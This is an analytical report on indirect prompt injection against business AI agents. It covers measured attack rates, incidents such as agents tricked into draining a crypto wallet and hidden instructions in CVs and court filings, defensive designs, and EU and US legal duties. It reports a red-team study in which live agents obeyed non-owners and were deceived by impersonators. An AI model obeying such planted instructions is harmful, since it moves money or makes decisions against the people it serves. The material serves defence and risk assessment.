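The best counts of injection attacks come from public web pages, not accounts-payable inboxes. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases and checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Website operators had placed about 81% of the injections. Across the study, common aims included protecting content and identifying bots. Only 1.8% were in comments and other user contributions, which are probably the closest equivalent to a stranger's email. The true number is higher because the search could find only familiar wording. For example, it would have missed an email that simply states that the finance director has approved new bank details.

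Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were also weak. They ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised affected pages. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models given a page as plain text, but only 0.2% to 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. How the vendor feeds documents to the model can therefore change *p*, even if the model stays the same.

Google ran a similar search and had to discard many false matches, such as articles about prompt injection. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's researchers describing the remaining cases as mostly experiments and pranks, with little sign of advanced techniques. The researchers also saw malicious cases increase by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

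Some attackers are already after money. Researchers at the security firm Forcepoint found a web page with a complete payment order for agents that can pay, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Criminals are also developing tools for such attacks, as Underhill reports, so *N* may well rise. Not every injection comes from a criminal. Alibaba Cloud had been sending visiting agents prompts that sought local data as an anti-abuse measure, and said in December 2026 that it would stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

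Few public incidents come with an estimate of the loss. In one that does, from May 2026, an attacker posted a disguised message that led two connected agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer cryptocurrency out of a wallet. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor whose summaries are AI-generated, values the transfer at $150,000 to $200,000. Giskard (2026), which sells AI testing, reports that about 80% of the money was returned after holders of the currency identified the attacker. If so, the final loss was closer to $30,000. *L* is therefore about five times larger here if it measures the amount stolen rather than the amount never recovered, and a company should not assume that it will be able to identify the attacker.

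A larger loss occurred in February, when a trading agent received a public request for a small donation and sent the person its entire holdings, worth $441,000, according to the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). The request contained no hidden instructions and the transfer was a mistake, so it does not belong in an estimate of injection losses. But the formula counts only attacks, so it understates the value of a limit on transfers, which would have contained both incidents.

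Two cryptocurrency cases are a poor guide to what an invoice agent might lose, and the wider data are not much better. In September 2026 the research organisation RAND examined public incidents and lawsuits involving generative AI. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that 599 of the 713 incidents concerned misinformation or deepfakes, and 150 of the 249 lawsuits concerned intellectual property or model training. The other 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits cover everything else, including prompt injection. Sellers (2026) writes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that companies that deploy AI "barely register in the data yet".

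Insurers have probably filed some losses under other categories. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the insurer Allianz believes confirmed AI losses are only "the tip of the iceberg", because many claims end up under cyber, directors' liability or product liability. Allianz sells cover for such risks, but its explanation is plausible because an accountant would probably record the manufacturer's stolen payment as ordinary invoice fraud.

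Waiting for better records will help only so much, because agents change faster than loss histories accumulate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring agents, makes this point and suggests using test scores as "quasi-actuarial data". That is sensible for *p*, but *N* and *L* must still be estimated for each deployment.

### Design choices that change the result

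The manufacturer has little control over how many attacks arrive, and it can influence *p* mainly through its choice of model and filters. It has the most control over *L*, which it can reduce most dependably with a deterministic safeguard, such as a payment limit in the accounting software. Instructing the model not to exceed the limit is not a deterministic safeguard, and neither is having a second model review the first. OpenAI's guide allows a reviewing model as an advisory check, but not as the only protection against an action that must never happen automatically.

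**Permissions.** Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that an agent should have no more than two of three properties in any session. It can process untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision. The invoice agent has all three, so the manufacturer would have to give one up:

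- It could accept invoices only through a portal where suppliers log in. New suppliers would then have to register before they could send a bill, and a criminal who took over a supplier's login would still get through.
- It could cut the agent off from purchase orders and supplier records, but then the agent could not match invoices at all.
- It could let the agent prepare changes for a person to make. This saves less time, and it fails if the person approves everything.

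Meta acknowledges that users may confirm warnings blindly, and that approval does not suit every background process. The rule is a good first check, but it does not distinguish an agent that can pay $10 from one that can pay $10 million, since both can have the same three properties.

A stricter idea is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. David C takes this from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger may send the manufacturer an invoice but may not edit its supplier records, so the agent should not be able to edit them while reading the stranger's email. The manufacturer would then need another way to process genuine changes of bank details.

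CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, separates control from data by using two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a program that specifies which tools to use and in what order, so text in an invoice cannot add a step. The other reads the untrusted material but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a set of policies.

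*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a standard set of injection tests, with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning. The loss should be greatest where the right next step depends on what a document contains, because the model that plans has to do so without reading the document. CaMeL also requires someone to write its policies.

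CaMeL would help the manufacturer only if a policy prevented account numbers taken from an email from reaching the supplier record without a separate check. Without that policy, an attacker would only have to supply the wrong bank details. The agent would follow its legitimate plan to read the supplier's new details and enter them in the record, and the payment would go to the wrong person.

OpenAI recommends enforcing limits as close as possible to the system they protect, so the payment system should enforce the payment limit. It also recommends showing approvers what will change and where the money or data will go. A clerk will probably approve a request that says only "update supplier record?", but might call to check if it shows that the supplier's account has moved to a different country.

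Limits can miss harm that does not depend on size. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices an expiring subscription and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a new contract. Approval also does not stop the agent from disclosing, by another route, sensitive data it has already read. If approvals make ordinary work too slow, employees may switch to tools that the security team does not control. For these reasons, a few well-placed approvals are better than many.

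Attackers often need several tries, so David C recommends logging enough to spot failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack before it works. In the invoice case, a week passed between the change of bank details and the payment, so an alert about the change would have given the manufacturer time to stop the payment. Logs help only if someone reads them, and detailed logs can contain personal data that the company then has to protect. To act on an alert, the security team must be able to both stop the agent and revoke its access, since stopping an agent does not necessarily cancel the access it has already obtained, as OpenAI notes.

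A delay can make an action reversible. The manufacturer could hold every change of bank details for five days and notify the supplier's previous contact. It would then pay some genuine suppliers late, and the delay would not help if the attacker controlled that contact's mailbox. Removing irreversibility from Xu and colleagues' risk score damaged its ranking of risks more than removing any other factor. Their score treats an action that only reads data as harmless. This is reasonable for a payment agent, but an agent with access to medical files could disclose them, and nobody can undo a disclosure.

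### Choosing whether to deploy

The company should first estimate the most it could lose if an attack succeeds. If it could not bear that loss, a low attack success rate does not justify deploying the agent. The company should look for a deterministic safeguard that reduces the loss to a bearable level, then ask whether the agent is still useful.

The second step is to compare the agent's benefit with the expected loss and the cost of the controls. Because *N* is a guess, it helps to calculate how many attacks would cancel out the benefit. If the invoice agent saves $120,000 a year in staff time and there is no approval step, 1,200 single-attempt attacks a year would wipe out the saving with the stronger model, and 77 would do so with the weaker one. With the step, which costs $3,000 a year and is assumed to always work, the figures rise to 58,500 and about 3,800. The manufacturer does not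 know whether it will face 50 attacks or 500, but with the step in place, both numbers are well below the break-even point for either model.

If the answer still depends on something uncertain, a pilot may settle it. A few months of limited use can show how many suspicious emails arrive, how many approvals staff have to handle, and how often the agent refuses genuine requests. A pilot cannot prove that the agent is safe. If the agent resisted all 50 attacks it met, and those attacks were independent and typical, the true rate at which attacks succeed could still be as high as about 6%.

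| Decision | Facts that point to it |
|---|---|
| Deploy | The company can bear the maximum loss, controls outside the model enforce that maximum, and the benefit exceeds the expected loss and control costs even on pessimistic inputs |
| Deploy with fewer permissions | One or two permissions account for most of the possible loss, and the agent is still worth having without them |
| Pilot | A temporary limit makes the maximum loss bearable, and the decision depends on something that limited use can measure |
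| Refuse | One success could cause a loss that the company cannot bear or undo, and the only effective safeguard would remove the reason for using the agent |

On these assumptions, the manufacturer should deploy the invoice agent with fewer permissions. The agent can match invoices and queue payments to accounts that staff have already verified, but it should not be able to change bank details. Most of the saving probably comes from matching invoices. OpenAI advises reviewing a deployment whenever an agent gets new tools, data or autonomy. The manufacturer should also review it when the vendor replaces the model, since the old value of *p* no longer applies.

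## What EU product rules require before an agent is sold or used

Two EU product laws determine what the vendor must do before selling an invoice agent in the EU and what the manufacturer that buys it must do when using it. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets requirements for AI systems according to their use. The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) sets security requirements for software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. Neither law sets a maximum success rate for prompt injection attacks, and the AI Act's security duties do not apply to most office agents.

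### Which agents are high-risk

The AI Act reserves its strictest product requirements for high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs outside assessment, such as a medical device. It is also high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example, and says that most AI systems pose limited or no risk.

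The classification depends on the agent's intended use, not on how easily an attacker can hijack it or how much money it can move. An agent that only sorts CVs is therefore subject to the high-risk rules, while one with access to a company's bank account may not be. The high-risk categories exist to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so they do not track expected financial losses, such as a company losing €40,000 to a fraudster.

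Agents that answer email, book travel or match invoices do not appear in Annex III. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also makes it harder to treat them as safety components. Under this amendment, a system used only for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience does not qualify as one unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess products.

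Some systems used in Annex III areas are exempt because they pose no significant risk, for example a tool that only converts CVs to a common format. The provider must document why it relies on the exemption. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption, and profiling includes automatically predicting how well they will perform at work. An agent that scores job applicants is therefore almost certainly high-risk.

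### When the duties begin

The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, largely because the technical standards were late.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for new general-purpose models |
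| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act reporting duties |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the amendment as a broad pause. Some duties that matter for prompt injection already apply, as the table shows.

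The high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. One lawful sale or first use of a type and model before that date also exempts later sales of the same design. A vendor could launch a screening agent in November 2027 and keep selling it without meeting those duties. However, agent vendors often replace the underlying model, and a new model can be much less robust, as Anthropic's browser results for Mythos 5 showed. A vendor would struggle to argue that such a replacement was not a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

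### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be resilient when someone without authorisation tries to use a weakness in the system to change what it produces, how well it works or what it is used for.

The duty to be resilient in Article 15 can be read as allowing for some successful attacks, because the next sentence requires technical solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Read alone, the duty could mean that no attack may ever succeed, which would keep language models out of all high-risk work, since nobody can guarantee that. On the more moderate reading, a 2% attack success rate might be acceptable for an agent that highlights passages in a CV for a recruiter to read,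 but unacceptable for one that rejects people by itself.

The Act leaves the numeric thresholds to the provider. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. A provider that chooses its threshold after seeing the results has not followed the Act, even if few attacks succeeded. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other relevant performance measures, which could eventually make providers' thresholds easier to compare.

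### Whether the list of attacks includes prompt injection

Article 15 lists several attacks that technical measures must address where appropriate, but it does not name prompt injection. The draft standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines most of the listed terms. It comes from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies drafting the technical rules for the AI Act. The table applies the list to the NCSC's example of a CV containing hidden instructions for the model to approve the candidate.

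| Attack listed in Article 15 | Meaning | Does the hidden text fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating training data; the draft also includes data used during inference or retrieval | Possibly, under the draft's wider definition |
| Model poisoning | Manipulating pre-trained components | No |
| Adversarial examples | Inputs with a small change that causes very different, unwanted behaviour | Poorly, since a whole added command is hardly a small change |
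| Model evasion | Altering a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs | Yes |
| Confidentiality attacks | Extracting information such as training data or the system's instructions | Only if the text makes the agent reveal such information |
| Model flaws | Not defined in the Act | Arguably |

Article 15 describes adversarial examples and model evasion as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Approving a candidate because of hidden text is a mistake when judged against the agent's purpose, which is to assess candidates, even though the model is following an instruction as its developers trained it to do.

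Even if this argument failed, the general duty of resilience would probably cover the attack. Article 15 introduces its list with "include", which suggests that the duty can also cover attacks it does not name. Inviting the candidate to send a CV does not make them authorised to alter the agent's output.

False statements are harder to classify. The draft standard separately defines indirect prompt injection as embedding *instructions* in data that an AI system later processes. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund email contains only a false claim of approval, with no instruction. A CV might similarly include a false claim that the hiring manager has already approved the candidate. Such a claim would fall outside the draft's definition of indirect prompt injection, although it could still count as model evasion. A provider that tests only for hidden commands could therefore miss an attack that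 Article 15 covers.

### What the instructions must disclose and the deployer must do

Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must give deployers instructions for use. The instructions must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and validated and that the deployer can expect. They must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level.

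It is not clear whether the instructions must give a number for cybersecurity. Article 15 expressly requires them to declare metrics for accuracy but not for cybersecurity, so a provider might argue that a description is enough. That argument is weak in the case of prompt injection, because a deployer who reads only "tested against prompt injection" cannot know what level of security to expect. A useful statement would give an attack success rate and its test conditions for the agent the deployer is buying, not only for the underlying model.

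Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, assign human oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, and monitor how the system works. The deployer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. An employer must tell affected workers before using such a system at work, and deployers must tell people when a system helps make decisions about them.

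A provider could try to shift its burden onto the deployer by writing demanding instructions, such as requiring a person to reread every document the agent has assessed. The deployer would then breach Article 26 by skipping this check. But the provider must still design the system to meet Article 15, so an instruction that nobody could follow in practice should not excuse poor protection.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

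A deployer takes on the provider's duties under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The last case could easily arise with general-purpose agents. If the manufacturer's personnel department asks an AI office assistant to rank the candidates in a folder of CVs, the manufacturer may become the provider of a high-risk system without anyone noticing.

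In that situation, the European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendment requires the original provider to supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose "known limitations and failure modes", and give targeted access for testing, where relevant. A measured injection success rate is surely a known limitation. However, the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Many vendors will presumably add such a sentence to their terms. An employer that makes that change anyway would have all of the provider's duties but no right under this rule to the information it needs to meet them.

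Under a separate duty, a vendor that sets out to build a high-risk agent must agree in writing with its suppliers, including the model provider, on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. Free and open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose models. The amendment also made breaches of both duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

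### What Article 55 asks of the largest models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from highly capable models and could spread widely and affect the EU market or society. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must test the model adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack.

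A single text that hijacks thousands of agents running on the same model could be a systemic risk, unlike one stolen payment, so a developer would find it hard to justify leaving prompt injection out of its adversarial testing. Article 55 does not require the developer to publish a success rate for these attacks. Article 53 gives the agent vendor a better legal basis for requesting injection results, because it requires developers of general-purpose models to explain their models' capabilities and limitations to firms that build on them.

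The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, will generally also supervise an agent made by the same company as its model. National authorities supervise most other agents. Anthropic's own browser agent and an invoice agent that another vendor builds on an Anthropic model could therefore have different supervisors, even if the same attack works on both.

### The draft security standard

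A harmonised standard would make it easier for providers to show that they meet Article 15, because following one creates a legal presumption of compliance. prEN 18282 is intended to be that standard for cybersecurity. It starts from the premise that nobody can eliminate every AI security risk, and calls for measures that suit the system's purpose, context and foreseeable misuse. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation.

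Clause 10 of the draft groups protective measures against each attack listed in Article 15 into prevention, detection, response, resolution and control of the consequences. Threats to generative models, including language models, share one undivided clause, 10.6, which is no more than about a page long, while data poisoning alone gets more than two pages. This seems a poor balance for agents, since a stranger with an email account can attempt a prompt injection but usually cannot reach the training data.

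Clause 11.5, on adversarial testing, covers how to identify relevant attacks, how to design and run the tests, and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. These assumptions can change the test results considerably, because an attacker who has practised on a copy of the invoice agent knows far more than one who has never used it.

The draft probably does not set a universal limit on how often injections may succeed. Its scope includes "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate, but its scope, principles and definitions give no maximum rate. Clause 11.9, on acceptance criteria, is less than a page long, which leaves little room for limits suited to different kinds of system. Criteria can also be objective without being the same for everyone, for example if each provider must set a threshold before testing and then meet it. The draft leaves overall risk management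 to a separate process, covered in a companion draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

For now, following prEN 18282 gives a provider no presumption of compliance. CEN and CENELEC's catalogue entry, *prEN 18282* (2026), shows that the draft went out for public comment on 7 May 2026, is not yet harmonised, and is forecast to be published on 12 January 2027. Germany's standards body, DIN (2026), took comments until 15 July. The presumption will arise only once the EU's Official Journal cites the published standard. Other standards for high-risk systems are also unfinished, including drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight listed by Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

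AI standards may be published sooner because CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to temporarily let them skip the final vote if the public comment stage ends positively. The comments are then held over for the next version, so if prEN 18282 takes this route, an objection that clause 10.6 is too thin might not change the first edition.

### Which agents the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to many agents that are not high-risk, because it applies regardless of the software's purpose. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning software or hardware sold in the EU that connects to another device or network. Remote processing counts as part of the product if the manufacturer designed it, or had it designed, and the product needs it to perform one of its functions.

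The Act covers an invoice agent that customers install on their own computers, and a phone app or browser extension that depends on the vendor's servers. It probably doesn't cover a service that customers reach only through a web page, although other EU security rules may apply. Vendors can therefore have different legal duties for agents with the same model and the same weakness, depending on how they deliver them. The Act also exempts free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and some products that have their own security rules, such as medical devices.

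Many agents send text to a model that another company runs. Because the agent vendor did not design that model, it is uncertain whether the model counts as part of the product. Either way, the vendor must assess the security risks of its product as a whole, and it could hardly do so without considering any published rate at which prompt injections succeed against the model.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products, including products they sold before that date. A vulnerability is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available.

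The theft from the invoice agent might trigger this duty. Publishing a test result does not, because a tester who succeeds in a laboratory is not a malicious actor. Once the customer sends the agent vendor the email and the logs, the vendor may have only 24 hours to send the early warning. An update that stops the agent from changing bank details would be a mitigating measure.

### Does a published rate show a known exploitable vulnerability?

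From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to make products available "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Products already on the market by then are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operational conditions.

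On a literal reading, a published injection rate above zero satisfies this definition. An agent's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions is a susceptibility, and the tests show that attackers can exploit it. The vendor knows about it because the model provider has published the figure. The definition does not require a catalogue number or an available patch. It also has no exemption for weaknesses that affect a whole technology, which lawmakers could have included.

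This reading would ban almost every language-model agent from December 2027, however well its vendor had limited the damage. The Act's wording suggests a narrower rule. It qualifies the rule with "where applicable" and applies it on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment. It also contains a specific provision for high-risk AI systems, which would make little sense if such systems could never be secure enough to sell. The manufacturer's duties to document and fix vulnerabilities, and to publish information about those it has fixed, also fit a specific flaw better than a general susceptibility to prompt injection.

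Test conditions also matter, and Anthropic's 90.93% rate for Opus 5 comes from a coding test, which is far from the practical conditions in which an invoice agent works. If the accounting software blocks payments to unverified accounts, an injected email may succeed against the model without letting the attacker effectively use the weakness.

The second view, that a rate alone should not make a product unlawful, is more convincing. Every rate above zero comes from particular texts that worked, and the organisation that ran the test usually has them. Once the vendor has such a text and can reproduce the attack on its own product with the default settings, it has a known exploitable vulnerability in the ordinary sense. It should block the attack or make it harmless before selling the product. A vendor cannot safely avoid this knowledge by refusing to test, because the Act requires regular security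 testing. A breach of the Act could also affect a compensation claim under the EU's Product Liability Directive.

### How compliance with one act counts toward the other

A high-risk agent may have to comply with both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Under the amended Article 42 of the AI Act, an agent that meets the conditions in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act also meets the AI Act's *cybersecurity* requirements. Those conditions are that the product and the manufacturer's processes satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act, and that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. A declaration that covers encryption and software updates but omits prompt injection should therefore not be enough.

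This works in only one direction, since complying with the AI Act does not prove compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act. A Cyber Resilience Act declaration also does not cover accuracy or robustness. The trading agent that gave away $441,000 did so by mistake, without any hidden instructions. If a high-risk agent made a similar error, the question would be whether it was robust, which the declaration would not settle.

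### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose that in January 2028 a vendor launches an agent that scores CVs and recommends whom to interview. The agent is high-risk, so the vendor must meet Article 15 and assess the agent's conformity before selling it. For recruitment systems, the vendor makes this assessment itself, without an outside body, so the agent may reach buyers without any independent test against prompt injection.

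The single-attempt rate is a reasonable starting point, because most candidates send one CV per job. If 100 of 10,000 candidates a year add hidden instructions, a rate of 0.2% means about one success every five years, and a rate of 3.1% means about three a year. The vendor needs to replace these benchmark rates with results from its own tests, and should allow for candidates sharing instructions that work.

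The person harmed is usually another candidate, who loses an interview and never finds out why. The employer therefore cannot rely on complaints to reveal the problem, and it may not notice the problem itself. The vendor could remove text that a human cannot see by converting each CV to an image of the visible page before the agent reads it. A candidate could still visibly claim that the hiring manager has already approved them, so the recruiter needs to see the CV beside the score and check such claims elsewhere.

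From December 2027, when the high-risk duties begin, the employer must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the agent, keep logs and tell candidates that it uses the agent. Until then, the employer can use the agent without meeting these requirements, though data protection and discrimination law already apply.

### An agent that pays invoices

The invoice agent is not high-risk, so Articles 13, 15 and 26 do not apply to it. The manufacturer therefore has no right under those articles to an injection rate from the vendor and will have to ask if it wants one. Adding a feature could change the classification. If the agent also scored the creditworthiness of self-employed suppliers, it would probably fall under Annex III, which covers credit assessments of individuals. Checking for fraudulent invoices alone would not bring it under Annex III, because the Act excludes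 financial fraud detection from the credit assessment category.

The AI Act does require providers and deployers of any AI system to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although under the amended rule they do not have to guarantee a particular level of understanding. For the manufacturer, these measures could include showing the clerk how a forged email can change what appears on the approval screen.

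The Cyber Resilience Act matters more here if the vendor sells installed software or an app. From December 2027, the vendor will have to supply a secure default configuration, limit the ways an attacker can reach the product, and reduce the effect of security incidents. An agent that can change any supplier's bank details as soon as it is installed would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. The vendor could meet them more easily by turning that permission off by default and letting customers enable it with an approval step.

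These duties fall on the vendor and others in the supply chain, not on the manufacturer as a customer. The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to an invoice agent built purely for the manufacturer's own use, because the manufacturer is not selling a product. But if the manufacturer builds its own agent to screen job applicants, the AI Act treats the manufacturer as the provider, as it does any company that develops a high-risk system for its own use.

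## Who pays by default under United States law

No federal statute sets general security requirements that a US vendor must meet before selling an invoice agent. Who pays for a loss depends mostly on older rules of contract, tort (the law of civil wrongs) and banking, many of which vary by state. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided who bears a loss caused by prompt injection, so lawyers have to reason from cases about hacked email, stolen card numbers and chatbots.

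In the closest decision, the judge punished an attacker, and there was no loss to allocate. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes the case, Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group, a Connecticut ruling from August 6. A litigant without a lawyer had hidden white text in his motions telling any AI reviewer to agree with him. The judge, reading the docket on paper, noticed the odd white space and took away the man's right to file electronically.

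### The supplier still wants its money

Suppose that the manufacturer, its supplier and its vendor are all American, and that the forged email causes a $50,000 loss. A buyer that pays a thief ordinarily still owes the seller. The forged email does not change this, because under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law, an electronic message counts as a company's own only if it was that company's act. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* reports that 49 states have enacted the UETA.

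Courts have sometimes looked at which side could have stopped the fraud. In Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment (2015), a federal court in Florida left the loss with the buyer, which could have phoned the seller to check the new bank details. In Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford (2018), where a hacker had got into the seller's email account, a federal appeals court ordered a trial on which dealer was better placed to prevent the theft.

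Neither case involved AI, but their facts are otherwise similar. If the attacker only imitated the supplier's address, the manufacturer will probably pay twice. If the email came from the supplier's real mailbox, the manufacturer can argue that the supplier should bear some of the loss. A published attack success rate weakens that argument, because the manufacturer left the checking to a system it knew an email could fool.

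### The manufacturer's claim against the vendor

The manufacturer would start with its contract with the vendor. If the contract has no term on injection, the manufacturer might rely on an implied warranty that the agent is fit for ordinary use, provided the court treats the software as goods. Vendors usually disclaim such warranties and cap the damages they owe, so the manufacturer would prefer to sue in tort.

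Under the economic loss rule, a plaintiff who has lost only money, with no injury to a person and no damage to other property, usually cannot recover it through negligence or product liability. The US Supreme Court gave the standard reason in East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval (1986), a maritime case about faulty turbines, where it reasoned that commercial parties can bargain over such losses in advance. Stolen money is a purely financial loss, so the manufacturer's dispute with its vendor will mostly depend on their contract.

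A buyer can sometimes get around the rule if the vendor made false statements. Many states allow a claim for negligent misrepresentation when a business carelessly gives false information to guide someone else's purchase, even if the only loss is financial. Suppose the vendor cited Anthropic's browser result to advertise "zero successful attacks" for an invoice agent that lacked the same safeguards. The manufacturer could argue that it bought the agent because of that figure. It would have no such claim if the vendor had advertised an accurate rate for the agent it sold.

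### Negligence claims by outsiders

An outsider is a party that has no contract with the company it wants to sue. The supplier is an outsider to the vendor, and the manufacturer may be an outsider to the model provider if only the vendor bought access to the model. To win a negligence claim, an outsider must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused its loss.

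States disagree about whether the economic loss rule also bars claims by outsiders. The best comparisons are suits by banks that had to reimburse customers after hackers stole card numbers from another company's systems. In Lone Star National Bank v. Heartland Payment Systems (2013), a federal appeals court applying New Jersey law allowed the banks' negligence claim to proceed, partly because they might otherwise have had no remedy. In Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets (2018), another appeals court rejected similar claims under Illinois and Missouri law. A supplier that lost money because an injected agent leaked its account details could therefore win or lose depending on which state's law applies.

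Foreseeability is easier to prove. Two decades ago a defendant might have called it bizarre that an email could cause software to change a bank account, but developers now publish success rates for similar attacks. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to misuse live agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and control of their own machines. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some were deceived by impersonators. The study did not estimate how often attacks succeed, several attacks failed, and the agents had unusually broad permissions. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that nobody could have expected a stranger to take control of an agent.

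*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses the argument that AI failures are foreseeable as a class even when nobody could predict the particular failure. Yao accepts that this helps to establish some duty of care, but objects that it does not show how to divide fault among several companies. Yao's view seems right for the invoice agent, because the model provider, the vendor and the manufacturer could all foresee an injection, but only the vendor and the manufacturer could decide whether the agent was able to edit bank details.

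The defendants will also blame the attacker. A third party's crime can break the chain of causation, but usually not when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A garage that leaves customers' keys in unlocked cars cannot escape liability on the ground that a thief stole one. Prompt injection always involves an attacker, so a company that had a duty to guard against it should not escape liability merely because an attacker caused the harm.

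The thief's share of the fault may still reduce what the others pay. Suppose a state allows the tort claim, and a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the thief, 30% to the vendor and 20% to the manufacturer. If each defendant pays only its own share, the manufacturer recovers $15,000 of its $50,000 loss from the vendor. If the vendor must also cover the thief's share, the manufacturer recovers $40,000. States differ on this rule, and on whether a jury may assign fault to a criminal who is not in court.

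### When does reasonable care require an approval step?

The best-known test for breach comes from Judge Learned Hand in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. A company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. If the precaution prevents only part of the loss, the right-hand side should count only that part.

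In the earlier estimate, phone calls to confirm new bank details cost the manufacturer $3,000 a year. If it also had to pay a part-time employee to check every changed account, the whole approval step might cost $40,000 a year. With 100 single attempts a year, the step would cut the expected loss with the 3.1% model from $155,000 to $3,100. Reasonable care would require the step because the $151,900 saved exceeds its cost. With the 0.2% model, the expected loss would fall from $10,000 to $200, and reasonable care would not require spending $40,000 to save $9,800. If the step cost only the original $3,000, reasonable care would require it with either model.

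The 15-attempt rates, 2.0% and 20.0%, can change the answer.

| Assumed attacks in a year | Loss prevented, stronger model | Loss prevented, weaker model | Does reasonable care require the $40,000 step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 single attempts | $9,800 | $151,900 | Only with the weaker model |
| 100 attackers, 15 attempts each | $98,000 | $980,000 | With both |
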